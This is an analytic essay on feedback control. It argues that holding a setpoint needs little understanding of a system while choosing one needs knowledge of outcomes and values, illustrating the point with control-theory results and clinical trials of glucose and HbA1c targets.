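# Stabilizing a system versus choosing its setpoints

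## Feedback, setpoints and the claim to be tested

Feedback control keeps a quantity near a chosen value, called the setpoint or reference value, by repeatedly measuring the quantity and acting on the difference between the two. Thermostats, cruise controls and aircraft autopilots work this way, as do the processes that keep body temperature and blood chemistry steady. All of them stabilize a quantity, which means keeping it near a setpoint that is already given. A person or another device has to choose the setpoint first, and the knowledge needed to choose it well may have little in common with the knowledge needed to keep the quantity near it.

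### The parts of a loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of an engineering textbook, begins with a house heated by a gas furnace. It is 50°F outside, and at 6 a.m. the thermostat's setpoint rises from 55 to 65. A sensor in the thermostat measures the room temperature, which is the controlled variable. The controller subtracts this reading from the setpoint to get the error, which is now about 10 degrees. Because the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve, and the furnace heats the house faster than it loses heat. When the temperature rises slightly above 65, the furnace turns off, and when it falls slightly below 65, the furnace turns on again. The disturbance, the outside influence that keeps moving the temperature away from the setpoint, is heat loss through the walls and roof, which wind and open doors make worse. The furnace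 is the actuator, the only part of the system that can counteract this loss.

"Feedback" refers to the closed loop in which each burst of heat changes the next reading, and that reading determines whether another burst follows. Nothing in the loop measures the wind or detects an open back door. All such disturbances reach the controller as a single number, the error.

How much the circle is worth can be put in figures, and the same chapter does so for a car's cruise control. Suppose that one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and that each 1% of uphill grade costs 5 mph. Write $r$ for the setpoint, $w$ for the grade in percent and $y$ for the speed. A controller without feedback fixes the throttle at $r/10$ degrees and leaves it there, so that $y = r - 5w$. With $r$ at 65 the car does exactly 65 on the flat and drops to 60 on a 1% hill. A controller with feedback reads the speedometer and sets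 the throttle at $10(r - y)$ degrees. Solving for the speed gives

$$y = \frac{100}{101}\,r - \frac{5}{101}\,w$$

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph, roughly a hundredth as much as before, even though the controller doesn't measure the hill. Feedback also leaves the car at 64.4 mph on the flat, which the driver can correct by setting a slightly higher speed. In both formulas $r$ is given, so the driver can use the algebra to work out how closely the car will keep to 65, but not to decide whether 65 is preferable to 55.

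Feedback can also go wrong. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to another control textbook, explains that a badly used loop can make a stable system unstable, and that feedback passes the sensor's noise into the system it controls. In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared a badly designed thermostat to a patient with an injured cerebellum who reaches for a cigarette. The patient's hand overshoots, swings back too far and overshoots again, and the temperature of the house does the same. So even a loop that runs without anyone's attention depends on someone having designed it well.

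### The hand on the dial

In an older house, a person turns the thermostat up to 65 degrees at 6 a.m. She chooses the setpoint, which the thermostat then maintains. She may be thinking of the gas bill, a visitor, or how she slept, none of which the control loop measures. Her objective, the reason she wants 65 degrees, is comfort.

A control loop can meet its setpoint without achieving the household's objective. As the Pearson chapter points out, when the thermostat is at 68 near a roaring fire in the living room, somebody working in the study can still be cold. The chapter also tells of a new man at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the man holding the thermometer under the cold tap. He had followed his instructions, which didn't explain what the reading was for. The textbook's moral is that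 automatic control is sometimes better than manual. That seems the wrong moral, or at least an incomplete one, because an automatic controller connected to that thermometer, under that tap, would have left the batch just as hot.

Sometimes different people choose the setpoint and stabilize the system. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby uses the children's game "Hot or Cold?" as an example of regulation. Tom wears a blindfold, the others put an object somewhere in the room, and Rob, who can see it, tells Tom whether he is getting warmer or colder. Tom wanders somewhat at random and eventually reaches the object without needing a map of the room. Whoever placed the object chose where he would finish before he started.

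The same division appears in a single person's movements. Wiener observed that a person wills an action, such as picking up a cigarette, rather than the contraction of particular muscles, and generally doesn't know which muscles the action requires. The body corrects the motion according to how much of it remains.

Machines can choose setpoints as well as stabilize a system, so the distinction between the two jobs is not one between people and machines. According to Pearson, recent thermostats detect whether anybody is at home and use the patterns they record to learn what temperature to aim for. Such a thermostat has an outer loop, which is a slower loop whose output is the setpoint of a faster one. The occupants' habits supply the data, so in one sense they still choose the temperature, although nobody in the house specifically chose 66.5 degrees for Tuesday evening.

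### Know-how and know-what

Wiener (1950) gave the distinction its best-known names, "know-how" and "know-what", in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He complained that American newspapers had made much of know-how since the atomic bomb, and he thought know-what was more important and rarer. In the revised edition of 1954, he describes know-what as what we use to determine "not only how to accomplish our purposes, but what our purposes are to be". His example is a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. Within a week or two, it was clear that the engineer was interested in the mechanism, and in how cleverly its inventor had overcome the difficulties of producing music by machine, but had no particular interest in the music.

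Wiener's definition of know-what covers means as well as purposes, so a person who has it already has know-how, or a good part of it, and the two are less separate than their labels suggest. A couple of pages later, he asks for more understanding of machines. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will be literal-minded, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father's wish for money as compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn need not make the decisions its owners would have made. Wiener would let neither kind govern human conduct unless people had first examined the laws of its action and knew that it would act on principles acceptable to them.

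Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave his most quoted warning, that we should make certain "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" rather than a colourful imitation. People usually leave out the condition he attached, which is that we cannot efficiently interfere with the machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to gather the information we would need. In one of his cases, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants could win on points at the cost of national survival.

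Wiener urges care over purposes because correction may come too late. That differs from the reason examined here, which is that correction may need little understanding from us. In the same article he takes close to the opposite view, writing that to ward off disaster, our understanding of our machines should in general develop *pari passu*, at an equal pace, with their performance. Wiener is the source of the distinction, but it would be odd to cite him in support of the claim that others might build on it.

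### Understanding a system and knowing what one wants

Here, "understanding" and "comprehension" both mean knowing a system well enough to predict the effect of a change that hasn't been tried. Someone who correctly predicts what will happen to the bedrooms when the thermostat is moved from the living room to the hall understands the heating, while someone who can recite the temperature of every room for the past ten winters has shown only a good memory.

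This is narrower than some current usage. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, define understanding as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject, which may be a mechanism, a constraint or a person's own purposes. Much of what they add also applies to the narrower sense. How much understanding is enough depends on the person, the subject and the task, so a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a technology well enough without knowing the same things. A correct answer, a confident manner or the feeling that an explanation was clear does not prove that somebody understands. But if a person's purposes counted as a subject of understanding, the claim that choosing goals takes understanding would be true by definition, leaving nothing to test.

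For that reason it helps to keep knowledge of the system apart from knowledge of what one wants. Take a heating engineer who can predict, nearly to the dollar, what it would cost to keep a house at 68 instead of 62 all winter. He has no idea whether the old woman in the back bedroom would rather have the warmth or the money. She knows that perfectly well and could not begin to estimate the bill. Each of them lacks something that a sensible choice of setpoint seems to need. (Whether wants can really be settled apart from the means of satisfying them is an old dispute in philosophy.)

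### The separation claim

Two recent papers on AI come close to the claim without making it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They call whatever sets the goals an entity and whatever it uses to reach them a system, and they let the two overlap to any degree. To be in control, an entity needs four things: a working control loop, the ability to set and reset goals, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts whose goals fit those of the whole. They consider being able to choose what to do just as relevant as being able to do it.

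Zhu and colleagues distinguish four purposes of human understanding: working out what to pursue, acting effectively (which includes finding and correcting faults), governing collective choices, and understanding for its own sake. If AI systems found and corrected all the faults, the other three purposes would remain. They treat this as a limiting case and explicitly decline to rank the four purposes. Their argument is conceptual, with two hypothetical cases and no measurements.

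The separation claim does rank. It holds that human understanding is needed less for correcting a system than for choosing and revising its goals, and the argument for it has four steps:

(1) Holding a given value needs little understanding of the system.

(2) Choosing among values needs knowledge of what each would bring and a judgement of its worth.

(3) People must hold that knowledge and make that judgement; they can hand neither to the machinery.

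(4) So where machines run a system, scarce human understanding should go to its goals before its corrections.

The first step could mean running a feedback loop or designing one, and the trembling thermostat suggests that the two may differ a good deal. The proof that a simple loop converges on its setpoint concerns running one. The second step combines a prediction, which takes the engineer's knowledge, with a value judgment, which takes the old woman's. Understanding, as defined above, covers only the prediction.

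The third step matters more than its length suggests. Without it, the first two show at most that choosing a setpoint takes more knowledge than holding one, and a machine might have that knowledge. The third step also combines two requirements, and one could hold without the other. Perhaps people must judge what warmth is worth but can leave a machine to forecast the bill. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) defends something near the third step for research. It argues that the affected communities and human institutions should keep authority over the goals, priorities and uses of science, and that none of this authority should pass to AI. It concedes that the boundary with scientific authority is blurred, because a choice of method can involve a value judgement, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences. The third step still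 requires more than authority, since a committee can have every right to set a target without knowing what the target would do.

The fourth step concerns only which need comes first when there is not enough human understanding to meet every need. Corrections may still require some human understanding.

The claim matters because it challenges the view that nobody can correct a system that nobody understands. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues that a community needs understanding to foresee failures, trace their causes and fix them, including failures in systems it depends on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that citizens under machine-drafted laws they cannot comprehend might lose the ability to take part in the legal system as autonomous agents. If the four steps hold, people could lose track of how such systems work and still direct them, as long as they understood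 what would result from each goal they could choose.

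## How little a controller needs to know

The separation claim starts from the idea that a controller can hold a given value with little understanding of the system. For the simplest kind of loop, a few lines of algebra show how little it needs to know.

### Correcting without a model

Suppose a controller sets an input $u$, such as the opening of a valve, and reads an output $y$, such as a temperature. The output depends on the input like this:

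$$y = g\,u + d$$

The gain $g$ is the amount by which one more unit of input raises the output, and $d$ is a constant disturbance. The controller has neither number. It has only the setpoint $r$, the latest reading and a rule for choosing the next input:

$$u_{\text{new}} = u_{\text{old}} + c\,(r - y)$$

The constant $c$ determines how strongly the controller responds to an error. Write $e$ for the error, $r - y$. The rule changes the input by $c\,e$, which changes the output by $g\,c\,e$, so the next error is

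$$e_{\text{new}} = e_{\text{old}} - c\,g\,e_{\text{old}} = (1 - c\,g)\,e_{\text{old}}$$

The disturbance has therefore dropped out of the formula, and each error is the previous one multiplied by the same factor. The errors shrink towards zero whenever that factor lies between −1 and 1, which happens when $c\,g$ lies between 0 and 2.

Take $g = 2$, $d = 12$, $r = 20$ and $c = 0.25$, which makes the factor one half. With the input at 0, the output is 12 and the error is 8. The rule raises the input to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and the error falls from 8 to 4, 2 and then 1. The input is approaching 4, the value of $(r - d)/g$ that someone who knew both $g$ and $d$ would have calculated. If the disturbance later jumps to 16, a new error appears and halves at each step. The cruise control described earlier settled at 64.4 mph instead of 65 because its throttle depended only on the present error. This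 rule, which engineers call integral control, keeps adding up its corrections, so the input cannot settle until the error is zero.

Choosing $c$ does not require knowing the gain precisely. With $c$ at 0.25, the loop converges for any gain above 0 and below 8. At a gain of 0.4 it converges slowly, removing a tenth of the error at each step, and at a gain of 6 it overshoots at every step but still converges.

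If the sign of the gain is reversed, so that $g = -2$, opening the valve lowers the temperature. The factor becomes 1.5 and the errors run 8, 12, 18, 27. Each correction pushes the temperature the wrong way, and the larger error then produces a larger correction. The error grows like this for every positive value of $c$.

Control without feedback requires far more knowledge of the system. *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* (Antsaklis, 2011) analyses a system with a single natural rate of growth or decay and a controller that acts on it without measuring the result. To replace the system's own behaviour with a better one, the designer must know the exact rate and starting state, and must measure any disturbance directly. A slight error in the rate leaves a remnant of the old behaviour, which grows if the system is unstable.

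### What the loop still needs

O'Reilly's *Review and Outlook*, a chapter from a book on feedback in computer systems, says a controller must know in which direction its actions will move the output. The size of each correction need only be roughly right, because there will always be another chance to fix the remaining error. The direction also has to stay the same over the whole range in which the loop works. For example, pulling back on the stick makes an aeroplane climb until the wing stalls, after which pulling harder deepens the stall.

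The effect of a wrong sign depends on the loop. In another of Antsaklis's examples, the system is stable by itself and the controller responds only to the present error. A weak response in the wrong direction makes the system more sensitive to changes in its own parameters, and a stronger one makes it unstable. The rule above accumulates error over time, so even a weak response in the wrong direction makes the system unstable.

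The loop also needs a rough upper bound on the size of the effect and a measurable quantity that reflects what people care about. The bound is needed because $c\,g$ must stay below 2. The man with his thermometer under the cold tap had the bound, but his measurement didn't reflect what people care about.

The controller must also have enough power to act. If the valve in the worked example cannot open past 3, the output stops at 18 and the error stays at 2 for as long as the loop runs. The rule keeps raising its command anyway, so when the disturbance eases, the command has to fall back into the valve's range before the valve moves. A controller also needs enough different responses. Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator can keep an outcome constant only if it has at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones. For example, a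 thermostat that controls only a furnace cannot keep a house cool in a heatwave, however carefully someone tunes it.

A control loop with ample power and no faults will still fail if its setpoint is unattainable. If a controller set to 110°C runs a hotplate under an open pan of water at sea level, the water boils at about 100°C, the error stays at about 10°C, and the controller keeps adding heat until the pan is dry.

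Delay can ruin a loop that would otherwise work. Suppose a bather adjusts a shower with $g = 2$ and $c = 0.6$. If the water responds at once, each step multiplies the error by −0.2, so an error of 8 degrees shrinks to about 0.3 in two steps. If each turn of the tap takes one extra step to reach the shower head, the first correction cannot show in the next reading. The errors become 8, 8, −1.6, −11.2, −9.3, 4.2 and 15.3 degrees, and the water swings between too hot and too cold by growing amounts. With that delay, $c\,g$ must stay below 1 instead of 2 to keep the loop stable. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) makes the general point that delays limit how strongly a controller may respond. The bather can fix the problem by turning the tap more gently, but he must first suspect that the delay is causing it.

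Finally, the errors have to be survivable, because feedback acts only after something has gone wrong. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant as it flies past. The bird's angle, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture all vary from shot to shot. The hunter can see his error after a miss, but he can't use it to hit that pheasant because the bird has already gone.

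Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive" and inferior for this reason, and they use a cow to illustrate a better method. A centre in the cow's brain makes the body produce more heat once the blood has cooled, but the cow usually responds before then. When ice-cold air blows past it, nerves in the skin respond to the cold, and the temperature in the brain rises without falling first. This takes more than an error and a direction, since the cow's nervous system must embody some relation between cold skin and the heat loss that will follow. The more harm a single error does, the more a controller needs this kind of anticipation, and the less the algebra above applies.

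### Blind running and blind design

While it runs, the loop in the worked example uses no information about the gain or the disturbance, but whoever built it needed to know a little more. The builder had to decide to measure temperature, and had to judge that opening the valve would raise it, that one unit of opening would raise it by less than 8 degrees, and that the valve would respond quickly. Each of these decisions required the builder to predict the effect of an untried change, which takes some understanding, though only a coarse one.

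A designer can often learn what a controller needs to know by trial, for example by nudging the valve and watching which way the thermometer moves. Bechhoefer observes that many experimental physicists first meet control theory when they have to adjust a commercial temperature or pressure controller, and that they turn to the semi-qualitative advice in the manuals' appendixes. He thinks this can be enough to get by but rarely gives the best performance. His remark and experiments in which people learn to steer a simulated factory without being able to explain it both suggest that much workable control rests on very modest knowledge. But trial, like feedback, is suitable only when the errors it involves are tolerable.

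Control is harder when loops affect each other. Suppose two rooms have their own thermostats and heaters, but a builder has crossed the ducts, so that each unit of heat warms its own room by 1 degree and the other room by 2. Either loop, running alone with $c = 0.25$, multiplies its error by 0.75 at each step and converges. Now suppose both loops run together, starting with one room 8 degrees too cold and the other 8 degrees too warm. The cold room's thermostat adds heat that goes mostly to the warm room, while the warm room's thermostat cuts heat that was going mostly to the cold one. The error in each room grows to 10 degrees and then to 12.5. Both heaters warm both rooms, so every sign is correct, and each loop passes the test that was sufficient for one loop, but the designer also needed to check how the loops interact.

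This limit is more serious than any of the conditions for a single loop, since few systems that matter to people have only one controller. But correcting a system still requires less knowledge than fully explaining it. In this house, it would be enough to know that the ducts cross and to connect each thermostat to the other heater.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby's title seems to contradict the idea that a controller can do its job while knowing so little. They concluded that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system must model it, and that a successful brain must model its environment. If they were right and having a model amounted to understanding, the separation claim would fail at its first step.

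The theorem itself is more limited. A system produces events with fixed probabilities, a regulator responds, and the event and response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how widely they scatter, is as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes, shifting probability from one response to the other could make the outcomes less scattered, so the regulation isn't yet successful. All of a successful regulator's responses to any one event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can keep a single response for each event without any loss. Conant and Ashby call the resulting mapping from the system's events to the regulator's actions a model.

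A list taped to a boiler-room wall would qualify: light the boiler in frost, leave it off in mild weather, and run the fan in hot weather. If opening the window works exactly as well as running the fan, a caretaker who tosses a coin to choose between them does equally well, but the simplest regulator always runs the fan. A new caretaker could follow the list for years. His actions would be a "model" of the building's weather, but he would not understand the building in the sense used here, because he would have no idea what to expect if somebody insulated the roof.

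Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they call those regulators unnecessarily complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem therefore doesn't establish what Conant and Ashby's title claims. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which rebuilds the theory with regulator and world as interacting computing machines, records similar complaints about loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth's verdict that the claim is false if making a model has its usual meaning of working out a system's variables, parameters and structure from information about them.

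The problem with the definition is clearest when the regulator does nothing useful. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green whose slopes carry the ball into the hole whatever the putter's angle. The simplest successful regulator is a putter fixed at, say, 63 degrees. A constant is a function of anything, so the putter's angle is a function of the hole's position, and the definition therefore counts the putter as a model of the hole.

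Thobani also notices that a regulator could achieve the lowest entropy by holding the outcome at a bad value. By Conant and Ashby's measure, keeping the nursery at a steady 40 degrees is as successful as keeping it at a steady 68. A reviewer suggested to Thobani that Conant and Ashby may have thought that confining the outcome to a narrow range was the hard part, and that where the range should lie was more a matter of choice.

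### The internal model principle

Control theory has a stricter result with a similar name that is directly relevant to the worked example. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states informally that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track. More exactly, for a very general class of systems, a controller that works from the error and achieves perfect regulation must contain such a model. If regulation also stays perfect when the system's parameters shift, both the feedback and the model are necessary.

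The rule derived above is integral control, which is Wonham's familiar example from ordinary industrial controllers. When the error is zero, the rule keeps the input constant, and the disturbance is constant too. The controller models the outside world only through this shared property. Its model contains no information about what the disturbance is, why it has its particular size, or what the gain is.

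Even this thin model determines which disturbances the controller can fully cancel. If $d$ rises by 1 at every step instead of staying at 12, and $c\,g$ is one half, the error settles at −2 instead of zero because the rule is always one correction behind. To remove the remaining error, the designer has to add a second accumulator, which keeps the input changing at a steady rate when the error is zero. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) treats the general case, in which the outside signals follow polynomials in time up to a chosen degree. The controller then needs one copy of the equations that generate those signals for each error it must bring to zero. The enlarged system can be stabilized only if it meets certain conditions. For a system with a single input and output, one of these is that a constant input must have a lasting effect.

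So the designer must know the form of the disturbance to eliminate the error completely, and the more complex the disturbance, the more the designer must know. But this knowledge is about the disturbance, not the workings of the system, and a designer who can accept an error of 2 doesn't need it.

Many control loops don't meet the assumptions used to prove the internal model principle. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind one general version in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. This version requires the controller to keep running without responding to the system once the system is on target. A controller that has to keep a noisy quantity within some margin of its setpoint cannot do this, because it must keep responding to the noise. The usual form of the principle also assumes that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly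 one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate in practice.

Even where the assumptions hold, the resulting "model" can still be useless for prediction. Thobani treats the spring in a bicycle's suspension as a controller and the ground as its outside world. On suitably chosen terrain, the spring meets all the criteria because its length mirrors the height of the ground. But nobody can run the spring ahead of the bicycle to predict the next bump. He constructs a similar case from a rock on a beach, with no continuing push from the outside world. He proposes that a real model must make predictions an agent can use, which is close to the definition of understanding given earlier.

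Virgo and colleagues keep the connection between regulation and models, but they treat the model as an observer's interpretation of the agent. They prove that whenever an agent stays within a set of good states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as new readings arrive. In the worked example, suppose an output within 1 of the setpoint counts as good. When the input is 4, an observer may attribute to the controller the belief that the disturbance is between 11 and 13. The observer needs to know that the gain is 2 to work this out, but the controller never had that number.

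The interpretation may also be trivial. A doorstop, which has no changing states, counts as believing that the door is somewhere it ought to be. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Because the theorem covers both, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must begin by building a model. They also note that a designer or observer imposes the good set, since it concerns what should happen and is not a physical property of the system.

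Work from 2026 has not restored the stronger reading. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adopts the version by Virgo and colleagues because the original assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, which agents with limited senses lack. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computers, still accepts that every effective regulator must contain a model. But it says that even a thermostat has one, and if a model that simple is enough, people could meet the requirement without understanding anything.

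### How much of the first step survives

The theorems don't refute the first step of the separation claim, but simpler conditions weaken it, especially interacting loops and errors too harmful to risk. Holding one measured quantity at a value, with a known direction of effect and a cautious response, takes almost no understanding from the person or device running the loop. The designer needs some understanding, and more as loops multiply, delays lengthen and mistakes become more serious. The first step fails for the hunter and for an unfamiliar plant in which one wrong trial could cause an explosion, so it is false as a general rule.

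The designer's knowledge can also go out of date. If a builder crosses the ducts years after the thermostats went in, a loop that had run well will begin to drive the temperature away from its setpoint. Anybody can see the error grow, but the cause is harder to find. An error that will not shrink may come from a weak furnace, a faulty sensor or a setpoint that the system cannot reach, and the controller receives the same number in each case. More power may help if the furnace is weak, but it will boil a pan of water dry if the setpoint is above the boiling point.

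## What must be known to choose a setpoint

According to the second step of the separation claim, choosing among values requires knowing what each would bring about and judging its worth. Choosing a setpoint therefore requires knowing which values the system can reach and hold and what else changes at each one, then judging how good the overall result is. A controller's error can help show which values the system can reach and hold, but it doesn't measure the other changes or the worth of the result. Medical researchers have studied these directly by randomly assigning patients to different setpoints for the same measured quantity and counting deaths.

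### Which values the system can hold

In the worked loop with the valve, where $y = g\,u + d$, the valve may open no further than some limit $u_{\max}$. The highest value the loop can hold is then

$$r_{\max} = g\,u_{\max} + d$$

With the earlier gain of 2 and disturbance of 12, a valve that opens only as far as 5 puts the ceiling at 22. A controller set to 20 can run all autumn with zero error. If a cold spell then cuts $d$ to 8, the ceiling drops to 18 and the controller can no longer reach 20. No one could have predicted this from the autumn's errors, which would have been zero whether the valve stopped at 5 or at 50.

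So whoever chooses the setpoint needs $g$ and $d$, the two numbers the controller did without, and also needs some idea of how $d$ will vary. She can learn part of this by trial, setting the dial to 22 and watching whether the error dies away, but that tests one value in one day's weather. (Some controllers search for the best setpoint automatically in much this way, once somebody has given them a measure of "best".)

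Besides the error, the controller's log records how far the valve was open, and so roughly how much gas the heater burned. Raising the setpoint from 20 to 22 degrees moves the valve from 4 to 5, which means burning about a quarter more gas. The log doesn't record other effects of the setpoint, such as mould on the walls or how well people slept.

### Two greenhouses

Suppose two greenhouses have the same glass, heater and controller, and respond to heat in exactly the same way. Both controllers hold the air at 25°C. The cucumbers in one greenhouse thrive, but the Himalayan blue poppies in the other die, because they are mountain plants that cannot stand weeks of warmth. From a cold start at 13°C, both controllers logged errors of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 degrees, and both were logging zero by the day the last poppy died. Choosing the setpoint therefore requires knowing what temperature the plants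 need, which the logged errors do not show.

The two logs match line by line, so any method that chooses a setpoint from the logs alone must recommend the same temperature for both houses, and it will be wrong for at least one crop. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a cleverer method. (The same obstacle faces anyone who hopes to certify a goal from a system's own record.)

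Real plants give off water, which cools the air, so a real log might show a small change as the poppies died. An engineer would still have to know what the change meant, while a gardener who knew nothing about heat flow could open both doors and look at the poppies.

The gardener could also connect the controller to a camera that measures how green the leaves are. The controller would then have evidence about the plants, but only because she had decided that she wanted green leaves. If the owner had turned up the heat to clear out an old crop before replanting, the dead poppies would be the intended result.

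### Blood sugar in intensive care

Critically ill people often have high blood glucose, even without diabetes, and hospital staff can lower it with an insulin drip. For a long time doctors ignored the rise or regarded it as a useful response to injury, and they tolerated levels of about 160 to 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). *Intensive Insulin in Intensive Care* (Malhotra, 2006) describes how blood glucose became a major target of treatment after a single trial in 2001.

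In that trial, Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues randomly assigned 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, to one of two blood glucose setpoints. According to The Bottom Line's *Intensive Insulin Therapy*, a review for doctors, staff aimed for 80 to 110 mg/dl in one group. In the other, they started insulin only above 215 mg/dl and then aimed for 180 to 200.

The rule for the tight group closely resembles the integral control described earlier. Staff measured the patient's glucose every one to four hours. If it was above 140 mg/dl, they raised the insulin rate by 1 to 2 units an hour; between 121 and 140, by 0.5 to 1; and between 111 and 120, by 0.1 to 0.5. They left the rate alone if glucose was within the target range, and cut the rate or stopped the drip if it was below. Staff didn't have to work out how strongly each patient responded to insulin. Morning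 glucose was 103 mg/dl in the tight group and 153 in the other.

In the tight group 4.6% of patients died, compared with 8.0% in the other group, which is one fewer death for every 29 patients. The trial's report, *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients*, adds that deaths in hospital fell by 34% and bloodstream infections by 46%. The investigators had planned to recruit 2,500 patients but stopped early, after their fourth interim analysis. The Bottom Line warns that stopping early can produce a false positive, and calculates that the result would have lost statistical significance if seven more patients in the tight group had died.

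Professional bodies nevertheless recommended tight control for intensive care in general. The Leuven unit then ran a second trial in 1,200 medical patients, who had not come to intensive care from surgery. Wiki Journal Club's *Leuven Medical Trial* reports that 37.3% of patients died in hospital under tight control and 40.0% under conventional control, a difference that chance could easily explain.

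*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the NICE-SUGAR trial, the largest test of the recommendation up to then, with 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals. Staff aimed for a glucose level of 81 to 108 mg/dl in the tight-control group and 180 or less in the conventional group, using a computerized algorithm to guide insulin in both. The average levels were 115 and 144. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients in the tight-control group had died (27.5%), against 751 of 3,012 in the conventional group (24.9%). That is one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points. Severe hypoglycaemia (40 mg/dl or below) occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the conventional group.

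The tight group's average of 115 mg/dl was above the top of its target range, so better control might still have saved lives. TGC-Fast, a trial published in 2023, largely answered this question. It had more than 9,000 patients, and an algorithm advised the staff who were aiming for the tight range. The control worked as its designers intended, with typical morning glucose of about 107 mg/dl in the tight group and about 140 in the other. But around 10% of each group died within 90 days, and tight control did not shorten patients' stays in intensive care.

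They were no worse off either, which complicates the lesson. In NICE-SUGAR, the bottom of the tight range was only 41 mg/dl above the threshold for severe hypoglycaemia, while staff in the conventional group began cutting insulin at 144 mg/dl, more than 100 above it. A setpoint that is safe under skilled control may therefore be harmful under poor control. Skill at holding a value affects which values are worth considering, but it can't show which is best.

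The alternative to tight control also differed between trials. In Leuven, most patients had just had heart surgery, and everyone received 200 to 300 grams of glucose by drip on the first day. The NICE-SUGAR patients were sicker and were fed mostly through the gut, while the TGC-Fast investigators withheld early intravenous feeding. Tight control may have looked good in Leuven partly because it undid some of the drip's effect. If so, the best setpoint for glucose depended on a feeding decision that is not part of the insulin rule.

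### Long-term targets for glucose and blood pressure

For people with type 2 diabetes, doctors set a target for HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that has glucose attached, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous two or three months. *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control* sums up the older view of this target as "the lower, the better". That view rested partly on a large British study, UKPDS, in which patients with an HbA1c below 6% had the lowest risk of complications.

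The ACCORD trial tested that view in North America, in patients at high risk of heart disease. The doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6% in one group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the other. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that the investigators planned to follow the patients for 5.6 years but ended the glucose part of the trial about two years early. By then 257 patients had died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* sets ACCORD beside two other trials of lower targets, ADVANCE and VADT:

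| Trial | Patients | HbA1c reached, intensive vs standard | Deaths under the lower target | Severe hypoglycaemia, intensive vs standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4% vs 7.5% | up 22% | 16.2% vs 5.1% |
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.4% vs 7.0% | down 7% (not significant) | 2.7% vs 1.0% |
| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9% vs 8.4% | up 6.5% (not significant) | 21.1% vs 9.9% |

The intensive groups in ACCORD and ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c, 6.4%, but deaths rose in ACCORD and, if anything, fell in ADVANCE. The ACCORD patients had started higher, at 8.1% against 7.2%, so their HbA1c had to fall further, and severe hypoglycaemia was six times as common among them as in the ADVANCE group. The final HbA1c values do not show these differences. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* mentions another difference that might explain why UKPDS gave a more favourable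 result than the three later trials: its patients were newly diagnosed, whereas those in the later trials had had diabetes for years.

Not everyone accepts that the lower target caused the harm in ACCORD. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* re-analyses the data, adjusting for patients who switched treatment, and concludes that intensive therapy reduced deaths. The adjustment relies on assumptions about why patients switched, which random assignment does not guarantee. A doctor choosing a target also needs to know what happens when she aims for 6%, including any switching that results, and the unadjusted death counts in the two groups show this more directly than the adjusted analysis.

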